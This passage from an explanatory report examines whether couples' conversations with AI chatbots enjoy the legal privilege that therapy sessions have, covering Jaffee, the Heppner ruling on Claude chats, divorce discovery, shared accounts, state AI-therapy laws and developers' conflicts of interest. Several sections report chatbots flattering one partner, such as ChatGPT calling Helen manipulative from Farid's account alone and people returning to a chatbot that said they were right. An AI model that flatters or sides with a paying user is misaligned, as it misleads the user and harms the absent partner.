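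These rules don't bind a judge, and CAMFT allows disclosures that the law requires, so a valid court order can override Helen's refusal to sign. To prevent the notes from being used in court, she needs privilege, a legal right to keep certain communications out of evidence.

### Privilege and joint sessions

The US Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapist's privilege in federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer, had shot and killed a man on duty, and afterwards had about 50 counselling sessions with a licensed social worker. The man's family sued and sought the notes from those sessions. The trial judge told jurors they could assume the withheld notes were unfavourable to Redmond, and they found against her. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the notes were privileged.

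The majority reasoned that therapy depends on trust, and that the privilege deprives courts of little evidence because patients wouldn't say damaging things without it. It also refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence case by case, since a patient can't rely on a protection that a judge may remove later. It extended the privilege to social workers partly because many people can't afford a psychiatrist.

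Someone could argue for an AI privilege on the same grounds, since many people who confide in chatbots can't afford a therapist either. But the argument about lost evidence weighs against it. People already tell chatbots damaging things without any privilege, so creating one would deprive courts of evidence they now get.

*Jaffee* doesn't govern Helen's divorce, which a state court will hear under state law, and it involved one patient rather than two. Privilege normally requires confidentiality, but Farid was present when Helen spoke in their joint sessions. Courts have disagreed about whether privilege still applies in that situation.

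In *Sims v. State* (1984), a murder case, Georgia's supreme court protected what a husband had said to a psychiatrist in joint sessions, even though his wife, the murder victim, had been present. In *Redding v. Virginia Mason Medical Center* (1994), which grew out of a custody dispute, a Washington appeals court applied to joint sessions the rule for two clients who share a lawyer. The sessions stay privileged against outsiders, but neither partner can use the privilege against the other.

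The Washington approach has some logic, because Farid already knows what Helen said and could usually describe it himself. But a therapist's account carries more weight with a judge than a husband's. If Helen knows that the therapist may have to testify, she has a good reason not to admit to the second loan in a joint session, which is the kind of harm to therapy that *Jaffee* was meant to prevent. California's evidence code gives Helen more protection, because a joint holder of a privilege can waive only their own right to claim it.

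Couples can also agree not to call their counsellor as a witness. In *Simrin v. Simrin* (1965), a husband and wife had made such an agreement about a rabbi who gave them marriage counselling, but one of them later wanted his testimony in a custody dispute. A California appeals court found that the privilege for clergy didn't apply, but it enforced the couple's agreement. Such an agreement may not be enforceable everywhere, particularly where a child's safety is involved, and it doesn't bind outsiders.

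If the therapist ends up in court, CAMFT tells her not to align herself with a client's legal position, and to distinguish her role as treating therapist from that of a forensic expert. She can say how Farid behaved in treatment, but she shouldn't recommend who gets the children.

### The Heppner ruling

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan heard the case of a finance executive charged with defrauding investors. After learning he was the target of an investigation, Heppner had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents fell under attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation.

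Rakoff rejected both claims from the bench on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons in writing a week later. He found that Claude isn't a lawyer and that the exchanges weren't confidential, because under its privacy policy Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner also hadn't sought legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Rakoff called this last point a closer question, since Heppner meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. If the lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

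The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy when he wrote them.

Heppner had also typed things his lawyers had told him into Claude. Rakoff held that even if that information had been privileged, sharing it with Claude waived the privilege, as sharing it with any other third party would have. If a family court applied this reasoning to therapy, Farid could weaken his own privilege by pasting the therapist's summary of a session into a chatbot.

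Rakoff wrote that Claude's not being an attorney "alone disposes of" Heppner's privilege claim, so a stricter privacy policy wouldn't have saved it. National Law Review understates the importance of this ground when it argues that the ruling depends on the consumer privacy terms and the absence of a lawyer's direction, and that changing either fact changes the analysis.

The opinion doesn't decide anything about therapists. But Rakoff quoted an article's claim that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined. A judge who accepted that claim could easily deny a therapist's privilege to a chatbot, even if its replies sounded like a therapist's.

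### Courts that protected AI chats

Other courts have ruled for users, but on a narrow point. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself in an employment case hand over information about her use of AI. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* (2026) reports that the judge found the request late, irrelevant, disproportionate, and aimed at protected work product. Kilpatrick's *Recent Decisions Spark Questions on Generative AI, Privilege, and Privacy Expectations* quotes the judge's view that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons". On that view, typing into one is unlike handing notes to an opponent. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that the judge didn't address attorney-client privilege.

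A federal court in Colorado took a similarly protective view of work product in *Morgan v. V2X* that March, according to Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026). On 3 June, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court ruled that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations can be work product if the person prepared them in anticipation of litigation. Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In On Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that he expressly rejected Rakoff's reasoning. He still ordered the plaintiff to disclose any of the other side's materials that had been entered into ChatGPT.

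Seeking the records from the AI company instead may not work either. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* describes a lending company that was suing its former president and subpoenaed OpenAI for his prompts, uploads and outputs. The judge blocked the subpoena on work product grounds, and the lending company said it would appeal.

None of this helps much with the conversations couples have before anyone considers involving a lawyer. The table applies both lines of reasoning to messages Farid might type.

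| What Farid types | If the court follows Rakoff | If it follows the Michigan and Texas courts |
|---|---|---|
| In June: "Am I wrong to feel betrayed?" | No protection | No protection, as he isn't preparing for litigation |
| During the divorce, without a lawyer: "How do I argue for the house?" | No protection | Probably protected as work product |
| His lawyer's advice, pasted in on his own initiative | No protection, and he may lose the privilege in the advice | Perhaps protected as work product, with attorney-client privilege undecided |
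| A timeline that his lawyer told him to prepare with AI | Arguably protected | Probably protected |

These are predictions, and a state family court needn't follow either line. The first row matters most for the couples in this report, because people who chat with an AI about their marriage are usually trying to understand a quarrel rather than win a case. Farid's shrewd questions about the house may therefore be better protected than his more private ones.

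### Chat logs in divorce and custody cases

The Washington Post found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). The true number is probably higher, since police and litigants don't present everything they obtain. Racovsky's *ChatGPT como testigo* (2026) reports that criminal and civil proceedings now use them, and that experts think the logs reveal people's intentions unusually clearly.

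Family courts are less well documented. For Futurism's *Poison Tongue*, reporters interviewed more than a dozen people who blamed chatbots for helping to end a relationship. Nearly all were going through a divorce, often with a bitter custody fight, and the reporters reviewed chat logs and court records. The article shows that divorcing couples had chat logs, but not that a judge admitted one as evidence.

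Family lawyers expect Rakoff's ruling to affect their cases. Ward and Smith's *Your Divorce Attorney Wants You to Stop Using ChatGPT* argues that his reasoning extends naturally to divorce, custody and property division in North Carolina, where both sides must produce relevant material that isn't privileged. The warning is probably right, though law firms have an interest in giving it because they sell confidential advice. ABA Journal's *Lawyers should alert clients that AI prompts can be used in court* reports that more than a dozen major American firms have advised clients about AI chats since the ruling.

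The law limits what a spouse can get. Weinberger Law Group's *Careful! What You Tell ChatGPT During Divorce Could Be Used Against You* explains that Helen would have to go through the legal process to reach Farid's account, and that a court may allow only relevant material. His question about the loan would be relevant to a dispute over the savings, but his complaints about Helen's sister probably wouldn't be.

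A chat log is also more useful as evidence against the user who wrote it than for him. Courts generally let one side use the other's past statements, so Helen's lawyer could quote Farid's admission to ChatGPT that he sometimes tunes her out. Farid would find it harder to use his own statements in the log to prove what he said about her. ChatGPT's opinion that she was manipulative should count for very little, since it was based only on his account.

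Couples' chats can also be disclosed in other people's lawsuits. In January 2026 a federal court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs, with identifying details removed, in a copyright case. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Even if the total were only ten billion, 20 million would be one log in 500, so any given chat would probably not be included, but neither partner would have a say in whether it was.

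OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for chatbot conversations to have legal protection like that for conversations with a lawyer. But in a privacy lawsuit in August 2026, the company argued that a user's claims were barred because she had accepted terms under which it may disclose prompts to third parties, as reported in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). A company can consistently want a better law while defending itself under the current one, but users who have heard only about Altman's proposal may expect more privacy than they have.

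### Who can release a shared account

If Helen and Farid both wrote in one account, either of them can usually release everything in it. Farid can export the history, take screenshots or show his lawyer the screen, and no rule like CAMFT's standard 2.2 requires him to get Helen's signature first. Weinberger Law Group's *Divorcing?* warns that shared passwords, cloud backups and family computers may give a former partner legitimate access even without a shared login.

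Under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, one person's consent can also be enough. The Act restricts what online services may disclose, but it allows disclosure with the consent of the sender, a recipient or, for some services, the subscriber. Whether and how it covers chatbots is unsettled. For a shared account, it might let the partner named on the bill consent to the release of messages the other partner typed. Helen could ask the divorce judge for a protective order, but Farid may have read everything by then.

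A log from a shared login has another weakness as evidence, because it records what the account sent but not who typed it. "How do I hide money from my wife?" would identify Farid, but "How do I hide money?" could have come from either spouse.

Copying the therapists' rule and requiring both partners to approve every export would be a mistake. If Farid had threatened Helen in the joint chat, the rule would let him block the release of his threats. A fairer design would let each partner export what they wrote and whatever the other addressed to them, and require joint approval only for one partner's private conversations with the AI.

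### Laws on AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, the best-known law on AI therapy. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

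Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, which took effect in July 2025, forbids AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care. It also forbids them from offering systems specifically programmed to do what would count as such care if a person did it. The law restricts therapists' use of AI in treating patients as well. The maximum penalty is $15,000.

How far these laws reach depends on definitions:

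| Use | Illinois | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| An app sold as an AI couples therapist | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Everyday relationship advice | Probably not, unless it amounts to treatment | Probably not |
| AI mediation over savings | Probably not | Probably not |
| A general chatbot | Unclear if it starts to act as a therapist | Probably not, unless its maker presents it as a therapist or programs it to be one |

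Illinois law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve "an individual's" mental or behavioural health. Helping two people argue less about money doesn't fit that definition neatly, although couples therapists routinely do this. The law also exempts self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy, which gives a company an incentive to call its product a "relationship coach" without changing much about how it works.

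Other states regulate the product instead of banning it. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires them to disclose that they are AI, restricts the sale of users' data, and bars companies from using what people type to target advertisements at them. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. One man's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026). A ruling in his favour could affect general chatbots much more than a ban on apps that call themselves therapists would.

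About a dozen states have adopted the Uniform Mediation Act, which creates a privilege for what people say in mediation. The act defines a mediator as "an individual", which most readers would take to mean a human being. A couple who let an AI mediate their separation might therefore lack the protection they would have had with a human mediator, and not know it.

### Therapists' own use of AI

Professional codes regulate AI through duties on the therapist who uses it. CAMFT expanded section 6 of its code in December 2025 to cover AI tools. Before using one in treatment, a therapist must consider whether it suits the client, explain its risks, benefits and alternatives, and obtain consent. Recording treatment requires written consent. The therapist remains accountable for every clinical decision, and must review AI-generated notes, diagnoses and treatment plans before relying on them and watch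 for biased results.

A therapist who wants software to transcribe her sessions with a couple should get consent from each partner if both are clients, although the section doesn't mention couples. If either partner objects, she has to offer a reasonable alternative, and she may not unduly influence the decision.

The section also applies to chatbots that a therapist recommends. Before recommending any tool that gives clients feedback or guidance, she must evaluate it, and she must keep checking whether it works. If she suggests that a client practise a difficult conversation with a chatbot, she takes on some responsibility for the choice, which she wouldn't have if the client had found the chatbot on his own.

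AAMFT's code sets similar requirements through more general standards. In *A Note on A.I. and Ethics*, Sanford applies the code's rules on recording, confidentiality and technology to AI. On her reading, therapists must get informed consent to record, protect information that software stores or processes, and understand a tool's risks and limitations before using it.

### Who pays and who benefits

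AAMFT's standard 3.4 bars therapists from providing services that create a conflict of interest that may impair their work or judgement. CAMFT adds that therapists must not continue treatment solely for financial gain, and may continue it only while it is reasonably clear that the client is benefiting. These rules exist because a therapist paid by the hour loses income when a couple gets better.

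An AI company's conflict of interest depends on how it makes money. If it sells advertising, it gains from longer conversations. If it charges a flat monthly fee, every extra message adds to its computing bill, so it would rather have a subscriber who chats briefly and renews for years. Either way, it wants people to come back, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to the chatbot that had told them they were right.

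When only one partner is the customer, the developer also has a financial incentive to favor that partner. Suppose 100 couples use an app, and in each couple one partner pays $20 a month. The developer makes the app more even-handed. The non-paying partners are delighted, but five of the paying partners, who would have stayed another ten months, cancel. The company loses $1,000 and gains no revenue from the partners who are happier. Farid might also pay a human therapist's whole bill, but the therapist's duties to Helen wouldn't depend on who paid.

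CAMFT members who work for a company must still follow its ethics code. If the company's policies conflict with the code, they must say so and take reasonable steps to resolve the conflict. A therapist who advised on the couples app would have to object if it favoured paying users, but the company could ignore her objection.

### A duty of loyalty

Some scholars would put a similar duty on the companies. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that hold sensitive data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers. In 2020 Anthony Aguirre and three colleagues applied the idea to AI, proposing that designers minimise conflicts of interest between an AI system's users and its maker, and disclose any that remain.

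In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal on the grounds that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company makes its money from engagement, that loyalty conflicts with loyalty to users, and a vague new duty may mostly improve the company's image. A regulator could address part of this problem with specific bans, such as Utah's limits on using people's conversations for advertising.

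Another objection to a duty of loyalty is that it is undefined when the users are a couple in conflict. If Helen wants to keep the house and Farid wants to sell it, no adviser can fully support both. The duty might even make things worse in Farid's private chat if a developer took it to mean agreeing with him about Helen.

Under existing law, a trustee for several beneficiaries owes all of them loyalty and must be impartial where their interests differ. A lawyer for two clients must usually withdraw when the conflict between them becomes too serious. Loyalty can therefore mean not profiting at the clients' expense, without advocating for each of them. The law could require a developer to show both partners this kind of loyalty. It could forbid the developer to sell what they confide or to favour the subscriber, and require it to tell them when the AI can no longer serve both.

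But a trustee normally has a document that sets out what each beneficiary should get. Helen and Farid have no such document, and a duty of impartiality wouldn't determine what the AI should recommend about the house.
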